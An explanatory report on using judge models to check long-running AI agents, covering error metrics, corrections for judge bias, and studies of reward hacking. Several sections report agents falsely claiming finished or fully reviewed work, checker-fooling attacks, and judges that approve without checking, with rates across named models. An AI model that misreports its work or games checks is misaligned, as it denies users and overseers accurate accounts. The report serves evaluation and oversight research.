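# Judge models for checking the work of long-running AI agents: accuracy, self-preference and reward hacking

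## What a judge model does and why long agent work needs one

A judge model is a language model that grades the work of another AI system, or its own. In this report, that work comes from AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a terminal, a file editor or a web browser. An agent issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, for as many steps as the task takes. Some runs now last for hours and produce work that can't be checked against an answer key. Human experts can assess it, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge model instead.

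In an engineering post on long-running applications, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a run that began with a one-sentence request for a music production program that works in a browser. One model expanded the request into a specification, a second wrote the program, and a third tested it and reported on the result. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The first report praised the design but pointed out that users could not drag clips along the timeline, the instruments had no control panels, and the effects had no visual editors. After revisions, a second report noted that the record button switched on and off but captured nothing from the microphone.

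The model that wrote the program is the worker, and the model that reported on it is the judge (some researchers write "evaluator", "grader" or "verifier"). The trajectory is the full record of the run: the worker's actions, what it saw after each one, and any reasoning it wrote down. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which the judge scores the work. In an earlier Anthropic run, which produced a video-game maker, the worker and judge agreed beforehand on the criteria for completing each stage, and the level editor stage alone had 27. The judge's verdict is its pass, fail or score. Its critique is its written account of what is wrong and where, such as the note about the microphone.

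### Three jobs for a judge

The most familiar job of a judge model is scoring a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models up to five hours per task to build web applications from written specifications. A browser agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then worked through scripted sequences of user actions, such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out, and marked each step as a pass or a fail. A sequence passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded, and an application's score was the share of its sequences that passed. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the judge. In the paper's comparisons between pairs of evaluators, agreement on individual steps ranged from 31.8% to 93.6%, so not every judge would have produced the same ranking.

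Judges also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the task is a sum, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with the correct one. A music program can't be checked this way, but a judge's score can serve as the reward instead. A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than on a leaderboard because they recur. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerifierBench* that a faulty checker can repeatedly reward the same violation or discard the same valid solution.

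The judge's remaining job is to decide, during a live run, whether the worker may stop. Agents tend to stop early. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives the example of an agent that finished without compiling several pieces of code, an omission that took days to find. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a /goal command for this problem. The user types a completion condition, and after each of the worker's turns a small, fast model checks the conversation so far against it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the worker continues, using the reason as guidance.

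Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a more thorough version. The user writes a rubric, and a judge that cannot see the worker's reasoning checks the product against each criterion and sends back the failures for another attempt. The default limit is three rounds and the maximum is 20. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that this raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. That figure is a vendor's best case from internal testing. The music-program post reports that the judge was worth using on tasks at the edge of what the worker could do alone but was unnecessary overhead on easier ones.

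### Why tests written in advance fall short

Programmers can check software automatically with a unit test, which calls a particular function and compares the result with an expected value. To write one, the programmer has to know the function's name and what it should return. Two workers who receive the same one-sentence request for a music program will choose different functions, files and page layouts, so a test written for one program may not run on the other. Tran and colleagues therefore used a browser agent, which depends only on what a user can see and do.

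The person who asked for the program may not be able to write tests for it. *WebTestBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that test websites, splits testing into two stages. The agent first turns the user's instruction into a list of checkable behaviours, then operates the site to find which of them fail. Novices who build software by describing it in plain language usually lack the expertise for either stage.

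Fixed tests can also fail good work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, on a flight-booking task, found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution, but the test counted it as a failure. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, the same model first scored 42%, partly because the grading code rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the grading faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

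A precise check is still preferable to a judge where somebody can write one. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a project on agents that operate desktop software, human annotators assessed 120 completed runs. A hard-coded check agreed with them on 113 and a judge on 95. The check could read the application's internal state directly, while the judge had to infer it from screenshots and the record of actions. Anthropic likewise advises using code where possible and a model where necessary. In a four-hour build, a model is necessary for much of the checking, including features whose form nobody could predict and qualities, such as a coherent layout, that no program measures.

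### From chat answers to agents

Judge models were first used to evaluate chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked strong models to pick the better of two answers to an open-ended question. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The team also described several biases, including a preference for the answer shown first, for longer answers and possibly for the judge's own answers.

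A judge can read the whole of a chat answer, but an agent works over many steps and changes things outside the text. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied judges to agents that operate websites and phones. In most of their experiments, the judge received only the instruction, the list of actions and the last screenshot. Its verdicts matched handwritten checks or human assessments in 74.4% to 92.9% of cases, depending on the models and the setting. Giving the verdicts to a web agent so that it could retry raised its success rate by up to 29% in relative terms, and using them to select good runs as training data improved a phone agent.

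Pan and colleagues allowed for two kinds of grading. In outcome judgment, the judge assesses whether the worker reached the goal. In their notation, every step of the run scores 0 except the last, which scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. In process judgment, the judge assesses how well the worker carried out the steps. Each action scores 1 if it completes the task, 0 or more if it makes progress, and below 0 if it contributes nothing.

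Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. The grader should check the actual outcome, such as whether a flight reservation is in the database, even if the agent says it has booked the flight.

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, argue that a final result alone doesn't show where a run went wrong. They gave coding agents 55 AI development tasks with a total of 365 requirements. The two best systems each met about 29% of the requirements but completed only one whole task. A developer who saw only the completion rate would have learned almost nothing about either system. The decision to accept a finished program depends on the outcome, but results for each requirement are useful for repairing or training the worker.

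Zhuge and colleagues also varied what the judge could do. When it only answered whether a requirement was met, it agreed with the consensus of three human experts on 65% of requirements for one of the coding systems. Agreement rose to 76% when the judge was given a map of the project's files, 82% when it could also read files, and 90% when it could also locate the relevant file. The projects were only a few hundred lines of code, so the 90% doesn't show much about how a judge would do on a four-hour build. The steady rise is more informative because each increase came from giving the judge better access to the evidence.

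### Reading the record or gathering evidence

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference between reading judges and evidence-gathering judges. A reading judge bases its verdict only on the work and any context supplied with it. An evidence-gathering judge chooses a check, such as opening a file or running a program, adds the result to what it has already found, and repeats this until it reaches a verdict. The sequence of checks may be fixed beforehand or depend on what the judge finds.

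The /goal judge only reads the conversation. It can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the worker's own output can demonstrate, such as a test result printed in the conversation. Nous Research, which develops an agent called Hermes, offers a stricter form of goal under which the judge may accept "done" only on concrete evidence, meaning a command result, a file excerpt or test output. This only partly solves the problem, because the worker still determines what appears in the conversation. If the worker on the music program reports that recording works, a judge that only reads has to rely on that report, whereas the judge in Anthropic's run could press the button to check.

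Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, describe an evidence-gathering judge checking a research brief about electric-car charging. The judge fetched every page the brief cited, searched it for the quoted words and checked whether the quotation supported the claim. It rejected the first draft because the brief gave no figure for a type of electricity charge and cited a news article for a company's losses. The second draft cited a document on the US securities regulator's website. The judge rejected this draft too, because the document was a press release filed as an exhibit and the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed, about 13 minutes after the start.

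A judge with access to tools may not use them. Nowicki and Bhat warn that judges usually fail by approving everything. A judge told to check that the brief covers a topic can find a paragraph on the topic and pass the brief without opening a source. Nowicki and Bhat recommend asking for something specific, such as a price per kilowatt. In early versions of Anthropic's application builder, the judge similarly found real faults but decided they were minor and approved the work. Anthropic rewrote the judge's instructions several times before it was usable, and it still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

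### Is checking easier than doing?

Using a judge that is no more capable than the worker makes sense only if checking work is easier than doing it. Sometimes it clearly is, as with BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure questions about material on the web. An agent may have to search many pages to find an answer, while a checker who already has the correct answer only needs to compare the two.

Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write programs that would check other agents' solutions to 222 tasks. A checker has to accept every valid solution and reject the invalid ones, while a solver needs to find only one valid solution. The checkers written by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. In one banking task, its checker rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up. These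 figures are for programs that models wrote, and a judge that gives its verdict directly may do better or worse. Such a judge may still fail a working version of the music program if it checks for one particular design.

A model that can do a task may still grade it badly. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded elementary math problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. In a small trial, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20, but only 3 times out of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 is an old model, and its successors are far better at mathematics, but the trial shows that solving a problem and grading an answer are separate abilities.

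These errors become more serious when the worker can benefit from them. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task it is meant to measure. Zhuge and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the older and more general form of the problem: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. If a developer trained the worker on the music program using a judge that saw only screenshots, a record button that lit up but recorded nothing would earn full marks, and training would make such buttons more common.

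Yin and colleagues' test cases included 798 deliberate attacks, which are solutions that exploit a gap in the checks, fake a sign of success or interfere with the checking itself. GPT-6 Astra's checkers let through 7.4% of them on average. A lower rate doesn't always mean a better checker. On tasks that involved changing the state of an application or account, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers let through no attacks but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

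## How the accuracy of a judge is measured

A judge that lets through no attacks but rejects most valid work is little use for deciding whether a run has finished, so one error rate isn't enough to describe a judge. A false positive is failed work that the judge passes. A false negative is successful work that the judge fails. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, 300 of the runs succeed, and a judge grades them all with these results:

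| | Work succeeded | Work failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 201 (true positives) | 154 (false positives) | 355 |
| Judge fails it | 99 (false negatives) | 546 (true negatives) | 645 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, here 154 out of 700, or 0.22. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful runs that it rejects, here 99 out of 300, or 0.33. The true positive rate (TPR), also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of successful runs that it passes, which is 1 − FNR, or 0.67. Precision is the share of passed runs that were successful. The judge passed 355 runs, of which 201 were successful, so its precision is 0.57 and 43% of the runs it passed had failed.

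These error rates come from an existing judge of web agents. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own judge, which had an FPR of 0.01 and an FNR of 0.32. On the same 1,000 runs, their judge would pass 204 good runs and 7 bad ones, so about 3% of the runs it passed would be faulty. The two judges reject almost the same amount of good work, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the lower FPR, which matters a great deal when 700 of the runs are failures.

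Some researchers count a detected fault as the "positive" result, so their recall is the share of faulty work that the judge catches. In this report's terms, that is 1 − FPR.

### Why plain agreement misleads

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the truth. The first judge gives the correct verdict on 747 of the 1,000 runs, or about 75%. But a judge that marked every run as a failure without checking would be correct on 700. In the next table, the first judge's two error rates stay fixed and only the agent's success rate changes.

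| | 5% of runs succeed | 30% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judge | 77% | 75% | 68% |
| Accuracy of always giving the more common verdict | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Faulty share of the work the judge passes | 86% | 43% | 4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

If most runs fail or most succeed, a judge that always gives the more common verdict, without looking at the work, is more accurate than this one. The share of faulty work among the runs this judge passes changes even more than its accuracy, from 86% when most runs fail to 4% when most succeed, so precision measured on one agent doesn't apply to a much better or worse one.

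Cohen's kappa is meant to deal with lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the 30% case, the judge passes 35.5% of runs, and 30% actually succeed. Two graders who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 0.355 × 0.30 + 0.645 × 0.70 = 0.558 of the runs. Kappa is therefore (0.747 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558), or 0.43. A judge that fails every run gets a kappa of 0. Kappa also depends on how often the agent succeeds, as the bottom row of the table shows, so a lower kappa on a second benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that the judge did worse there.

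*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that doesn't have this problem. J is TPR − FPR, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad work equally often. The first judge has a J of 0.45 and the second 0.67. Balanced accuracy, (J + 1) / 2, rescales J so that chance is 0.5. J is also the fraction of a true difference between two agents that appears in their pass rates, on average. If the agents' true success rates differ by 10 points, the first judge's pass rates for them will differ by only 4.5 points on average.

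Collot and colleagues describe two judges that look for policy violations, tested on 1,000 responses of which 83 were violations. The first judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms. The second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge has the higher accuracy, at 90% against 85%, because most responses were harmless. The first has the higher J (the share of violations caught minus the share of harmless responses flagged), at 0.61 against 0.49. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% when choosing by accuracy.

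J gives both error rates equal weight. This works when ranking models, but a developer who uses a judge to accept finished work may care far more about false positives, so Collot and colleagues advise also checking each error rate separately.

### Correcting an observed pass rate

The first judge passes 35.5% of the runs although only 30% succeeded. If its error rates are known, simple algebra can recover the true figure. The runs it passes are the successes it recognises plus the failures it misses:

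observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Subtracting FPR from both sides leaves (TPR − FPR) × true rate on the right, so:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first judge, this gives (0.355 − 0.22) / (0.67 − 0.22) = 0.135 / 0.45 = 0.30. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

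They also show that the uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. It is correct only when the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 40% for the first judge. The judge overstates success rates below that point and understates those above it, so weak and strong agents look more alike than they are. For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 62.5% of the time.

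The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by their difference, J. With a J of 0.45, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 2.2 points in the corrected rate. With a J of 0.1, it becomes 10 points. With a J of zero, the correction is undefined because it would divide by zero. The error rates are also uncertain, since developers estimate them from a limited number of runs that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.1 that passes 30% of the work, a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 labelled examples, no matter how many more the judge grades.

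*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the correction formula with prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's average verdict by the average gap between human labels and verdicts on the labelled runs. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts carry little information. The paper proves that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the correction in large samples.

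To apply their variance formulas to the example, suppose that people label another 200 runs chosen at random. With those labels alone, the 95% interval extends 6.4 points on either side of the 30% success rate. Adding the first judge's 1,000 verdicts through the correction formula widens this to about 15 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. Tuned prediction-powered inference gives 5.8 points, slightly narrower than with the human labels alone. With the second judge, the correction formula gives 6.7 points and the tuned method 4.6. A mediocre judge adds very little precision to a few hundred human labels, even when it has graded many more runs. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they assessed made the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone.

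One advantage of the older formula is that it still works if the labelled runs come from an agent with a different success rate, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. In that case, a developer could reuse labels they have already paid for when evaluating the next model. Prediction-powered inference requires labelled runs that resemble the ones being estimated.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge can rank two models in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.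 The tuned method, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes results from a judge say whether the results were corrected, and report both error rates and J with confidence intervals. A comparison of two models should also include the difference in J between them. If J is low or differs between the models, researchers should make a weaker claim rather than choose the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

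### Where the truth comes from

These calculations all require knowing which runs actually succeeded. People usually decide this, and they often disagree. Rosset and colleagues had at least two annotators assess each of 106 web runs. Kappa between annotators was 0.57 on whether the run achieved its goal and 0.45 on whether the agent carried out the steps well.

The annotators then read the new judge's reasoning and could revise their labels. They changed about 17% of their outcome labels, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. They may have made some of these changes out of deference to the judge, but one annotator described specific mistakes. In one case, the agent had searched for the cheapest suitable car with all the right filters, and the annotator had overlooked a cheaper one in the results. The judge's FNR was 0.62 against the original labels and 0.35 against the revised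 ones, so part of its apparent excessive strictness was probably human error. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 runs that annotators for another benchmark had labelled successful, and rejected 8 of them under their own guidelines.

Agreement between annotators also depends on the question. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied agents that handle airline and retail requests by changing records in a database. Two annotators labelled 120 episodes. Their kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent handled the request correctly and 0.48 on whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. On whether the agent followed the written policy, kappa was only 0.31, even after a meeting to agree on the criteria. The study's four automatic graders matched 60% to 67% of the final policy labels, while answering "compliant" every time would have matched 69%. With labels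 this uncertain, it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the graders.

Unstable labels also make any correction fitted to them less reliable. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that corrections for some metrics remain stable whichever annotator supplies the labels, while corrections for other metrics change with the annotator.

Researchers can avoid human labels by planting faults themselves. They introduce a fault at a known point in a correct run, which ensures that the label is right, and then check whether the judge detects it. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the procedure. The test set contained 100 correct runs and 300 with one planted fault each, such as a refund issued without the eligibility check.

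Comparing each damaged run with its original shows whether a judge is detecting faults or just flagging many runs. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged 33% of the correct ones. Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the undamaged originals just as often, so it had not detected these faults. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference between the flag rates for faulty and correct runs.

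Small samples also leave a judge's error rate uncertain. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step and showed it the whole run, it flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate still extends to 3.6%. At that rate, nearly half of the judge's flags would be false alarms if only 5% of real runs were faulty.

The main weakness of planted faults is that they may not resemble agents' real mistakes. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damages correct trajectories in nine ways, including swapping a tool's name, inserting a call to an invented tool and cutting the run off halfway. KC acknowledges that these faults are deliberately clear-cut and leave out subtler errors. A judge could catch all of them and still miss an agent's plausible misreading of the request. The labels are also reliable only if the original run was correct, which somebody has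 to verify.

For some tasks, researchers can check a judge's verdict against the final state of the environment. Im's benchmark compares the database after each episode with the state it should be in. In one episode, an agent cancelled an airline reservation against policy. The conversation ended politely and the judge passed it, but the database check failed it. Over 2,160 episodes, the judge and the database check agreed only 56% of the time. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98% of the time, so repeating the test would not have revealed its errors.

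Im estimates that the database check agreed with the human labels on whether the agent handled the request correctly in 82% of episodes, compared with 58% for the judge. The database check passed work that people failed in about 7% of episodes and failed work that people passed in 11%.

An agent can also reach a correct final state by taking actions it shouldn't. Im cites an earlier study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) addresses this problem by planting faults in verified runs of a medical-records agent and noting which of the faulty runs the benchmark's own grader still passes.

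A state check, like other tests written in advance, rarely suits open-ended work. For such work, developers have to rely mainly on human labels and planted faults.

### How the choice of judge changes the result

A score can change when the judge is replaced, even if the labels stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on four datasets. Four of the judges were versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the other four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. In most of the tests, the judge chose the better of two chat answers, so the error rates don't apply directly to long agent runs.

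Larger judges were not always more accurate. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest Qwen3 to 68% for the largest. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, it was 78% for the smallest and 77% for the largest. Yang and colleagues tested each step from one model to the next on three of the four datasets. After correcting for multiple tests, they found a significant gain only in the step from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters, and only on two datasets. None of the MiniMax upgrades brought a significant gain. No judge came first on all four datasets, including the two from other developers that served as references.

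Yang and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers. The smallest Qwen3 changed its preference in 32% of cases and the MiniMax models in 12% to 15%, with the newest MiniMax release at the top of that range. To test for a bias towards longer answers, they added harmless filler text. On this measure the smallest Qwen3 scored 0.55 and the MiniMax models about 0.13. Judges that were more accurate on LLMBar tended to change their preference less often, but all eight changed it in some cases.

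Accuracy alone doesn't always show how serious these reversals are. KC tested a small Qwen2.5 model on answers in Swahili, and the model preferred the undamaged answer 66% of the time. When the answers changed places, it gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. These figures are rough because the test used ten reference answers per language.

The software that runs a judge can also affect its score. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, pairs of judges debated before deciding, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first round and the last. But the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and it did not log how often this happened. The team therefore did not attribute the gain to the debate. They recommend publishing the number of readable verdicts, the rule for unreadable ones, and the results of tests with reversed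 order and added filler.

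## Unfinished work reported as finished, and whether a second model notices

When a judge decides whether a long run can stop, the most important fault for it to catch is unfinished work that the worker reports as finished. A person who hands over a four-hour task often reads only the final report, and some judges are given little more. Suppose the worker on the music program reports that it tested every effect, when in fact it never opened three of them. If the judge accepts the report, the run ends and any fault in those effects stays in the program until a user finds it.

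A report overclaims when it asserts work that, according to the trajectory, the worker did not do. Overclaiming is separate from doing poor work. A worker can deliver a correct program and still overclaim by inventing a test run, or fail at the task without overclaiming if it admits the failure. A checker can find overclaims by comparing the report with the trajectory, without deciding whether the worker meant to deceive. Researchers can therefore count overclaims even in work whose quality is hard to grade.

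### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* using OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a brief. They planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a backup job that reports success while failing.

| Task | What the brief has to settle | Files | Planted defects |
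|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | The main risks of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | What to fix first in a system's configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Release check | Whether to ship a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Proof review | Whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning | Which items a software team should tackle next | 519 | 3 |

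Every task was feasible. The tools worked, and each collection fitted into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to hide anything and asked them to say how they had scoped their review. The proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

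A program measured how much an agent had read by searching the output of the agent's tool calls for lines from the files. A file counted as touched if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. This standard is lenient. In 18% of the runs that touched every file, the agent saw fewer than half of the lines. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's report and the list of touched and untouched files, and decided how the report dealt with any gap in the agent's reading.

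Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the report was misleading, meaning it either falsely claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The percentages in the table are shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
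| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
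| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Grok-4.6's reports rarely contained a false claim but usually left out the unfinished work, so a judge that only looked for false statements would miss most of the misleading ones. Claude Opus 5's reports always covered how much of the work was done, and either listed the unfinished part or falsely described the work as complete.

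Reviews with a false claim of full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews that touched every file. Unread files explain much of the difference. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and only 2% when they had not. When agents disclosed a gap in coverage, their reviews missed even more defects, 77%, but the reader knew the review was incomplete. When agents falsely claim full coverage, the reader can't tell their reviews from the more accurate ones that touched every file.

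Models sometimes approved faulty work even after reading it. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The team suggests that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file.

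These agents were the workers in the experiment, but their task was to review files, as a judge does. A judge that behaved the same way would read part of a worker's output, report that it had checked everything and miss many of the faults. Adding a second model therefore adds a second report to check. An operator could apply the same measurement to the judge, using its tool calls to see which files it opened.

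Dividing the work among more agents improved coverage. In a follow-up experiment, six Claude and GPT-5.6 models repeated the tasks with instructions that either required or prohibited launching other agents (subagents) to do part of the work. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of defects reported rose from 50% to 70%. However, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

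Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not make reporting more honest, which is true of the reviews that remained incomplete. But fewer reviews were incomplete with subagents, so misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. Within each model family, more capable models were no more open about incomplete reviews than less capable ones.

The headline rates apply to long, tedious reviews. The team developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus and made them demanding partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. Five tasks of this kind can't show how often agents overclaim in general.

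### Reports from everyday work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of ordinary coding-agent sessions that developers had agreed to log publicly. They compared each report with the record of the work before it and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57. These counts include mistakes such as a wrong explanation of a bug, as well as overclaiming.

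To find out what agents get wrong, the team separately classified 339 claims from cases where a user objected and the agent then conceded the point. Some claims fell into more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69% | "Done", although the change never reached the place the user had specified |
| Misreported observations | 13% | 14 pending tasks, when the folder held 10 |
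| Faulty technical explanations | 12% | A guess about why audio was silent, presented as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | A healthy status for an old version, credited to the new one |

Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In the first example, the agent merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but then sent the result to the wrong repository. In another, an agent tested a plugin on its own with a simulated client for 19 milliseconds and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A judge has to check whether the tests establish what the report claims, because a judge that checks only whether they passed would approve both reports.

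The classified claims came only from errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so the mix among unnoticed errors may differ. A larger study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, has the same limit. They searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118 such episodes. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.6% of them, less often than breaking an explicit instruction or misreading what the developer wanted. That figure is a share of recorded problems, not of sessions, and it excludes every false report that the developer believed.

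Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, but the share of problems that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. The rise was not statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions alone. Inaccurate self-reports make up a larger share of problems on the command line, so growing use of command-line agents may explain part of the rise. Among problems of all kinds whose resolution is visible in the logs, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3% of cases and needed the developer to object in 91%.

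Severe cases are much less common. A judge model screened 8,600 real sessions and found severe overselling in about 2%. "Severe" meant blatant misreporting or serious consequences, such as untested code going live. This is compatible with false claims in 37% of reports, because that figure includes reports with only a single wrong count.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate of false completion claims when coding agents were asked to build or improve other AI agents. The coding agents' own records contradicted 6 of their 42 final reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on trying to improve an existing one. All nine claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a judge can give more weight to an admission of failure than to a claim of success.

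The agents that the builders delivered also reported unfinished work as finished. In a task to extend a documentation tool called OpenWiki, one agent passed every automatic validity check and declared its run complete, but left four of its five required output categories empty in every test case.

### Whether a fresh judge notices

A second model can catch many false claims if it can see the evidence. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks with simulated robot arms, such as standing dominoes in a row to topple in sequence. The agent had to declare when it was finished, and a separate program then checked the physical result. The two agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. When they failed a task, Claude Code still declared success 82% of the time and Codex 71%. The agents made most of these false claims without taking a final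 look at the scene.

Bai and colleagues then gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the task instruction, a hint and the last camera images that the worker had received before declaring success. This judge detected 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. In the domino task, Codex reported success even though its own output mentioned that a blue domino had fallen during handling. The judge's response identified the domino as lying flat and breaking the chain. For Codex, the worker and the judge were the same model, and the judge had no evidence beyond what the worker already had.

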